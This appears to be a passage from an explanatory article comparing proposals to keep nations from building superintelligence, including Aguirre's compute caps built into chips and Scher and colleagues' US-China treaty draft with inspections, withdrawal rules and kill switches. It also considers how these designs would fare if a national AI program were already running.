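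His limits would apply to running AI as well as training it, to prevent systems from becoming too fast as well as too powerful. In one example, the caps are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for operation. Governments would write the caps into law and have manufacturers build them into AI chips, much as phone makers build in security features. A leader that wanted to break its promise would then have to bypass the limits in its own chips. Companies would also face strict liability for harm from systems that were highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once.

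Aguirre argues that AI tools without that combination of traits could still transform medicine and science. He also argues that governments could keep countries from building AGI by enforcing the caps through the few companies that make specialized chips, though this gets harder as China builds its own chip industry. He accepts that people might one day choose to build something more powerful, but he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision, which would again require someone to decide who votes.

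Scher and colleagues describe in much more detail how two rivals could keep each other below the line. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need prior written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because algorithms improve so fast. By their figures, the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a single H100 could do after three years what 16 had done before, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

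The draft's voting rule is a weakness. Countries could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty.

Both countries would therefore depend on their own intelligence agencies, which would receive all the data that the treaty's technical staff collected. A country with credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence could use cyberattacks or military force against the project without the council's prior approval. It would have to name its target and say what would make it end the attack, and members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. These rules would put the sabotage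 threat described by Hendrycks and colleagues into a treaty. They might make an attack less likely to start a war, but a nuclear power might break its promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues plan more carefully for a country's withdrawal. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and then remove or disable its AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members could add stronger measures, such as kill switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's data centers, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. The treaty is meant to keep every country in the earlier situation from the example, where the penalty is still larger than the gain.

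The draft treaty lets member countries keep their chips, so one could abandon the treaty and try to build superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Scher and colleagues admit that destroying the chips would be safer, since rebuilding the industry might take a decade or more. They let countries keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

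A bigger objection is that neither government wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist, but think it would if leaders understood the danger. They suggest starting with joint declarations and voluntary disclosures, and later adding secure lines between senior officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. The new US–China incident channel resembles the secure lines, but doesn't include the reports or advance notice.

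### What if a national program already exists?

None of these four designs starts from a crash program already running. Forethought treats an American government project as an alternative to its own plan, in which the joint organisation would hire companies to do the work. Hausenloy and colleagues start with private laboratories and national bans, and Aguirre starts with national regulation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* does start from a central project, but the verification team it recommends would only prepare for a possible agreement.

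Converting an existing program would be much harder than starting a shared one. To meet Forethought's terms, the United States would have to move half of the computing power abroad and let foreign governments lock a model that its own officials had already been using. Those officials could secretly copy the model first, and no later inspection could prove that they hadn't.

Scher and colleagues assume that large secret government data centers probably don't exist yet, and warn that building them could undermine the treaty. They designed their rules mainly to stop anyone from training dangerous models. If a crash program had already produced one, inspectors would have to control every computer that could run it, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures than those in their draft.
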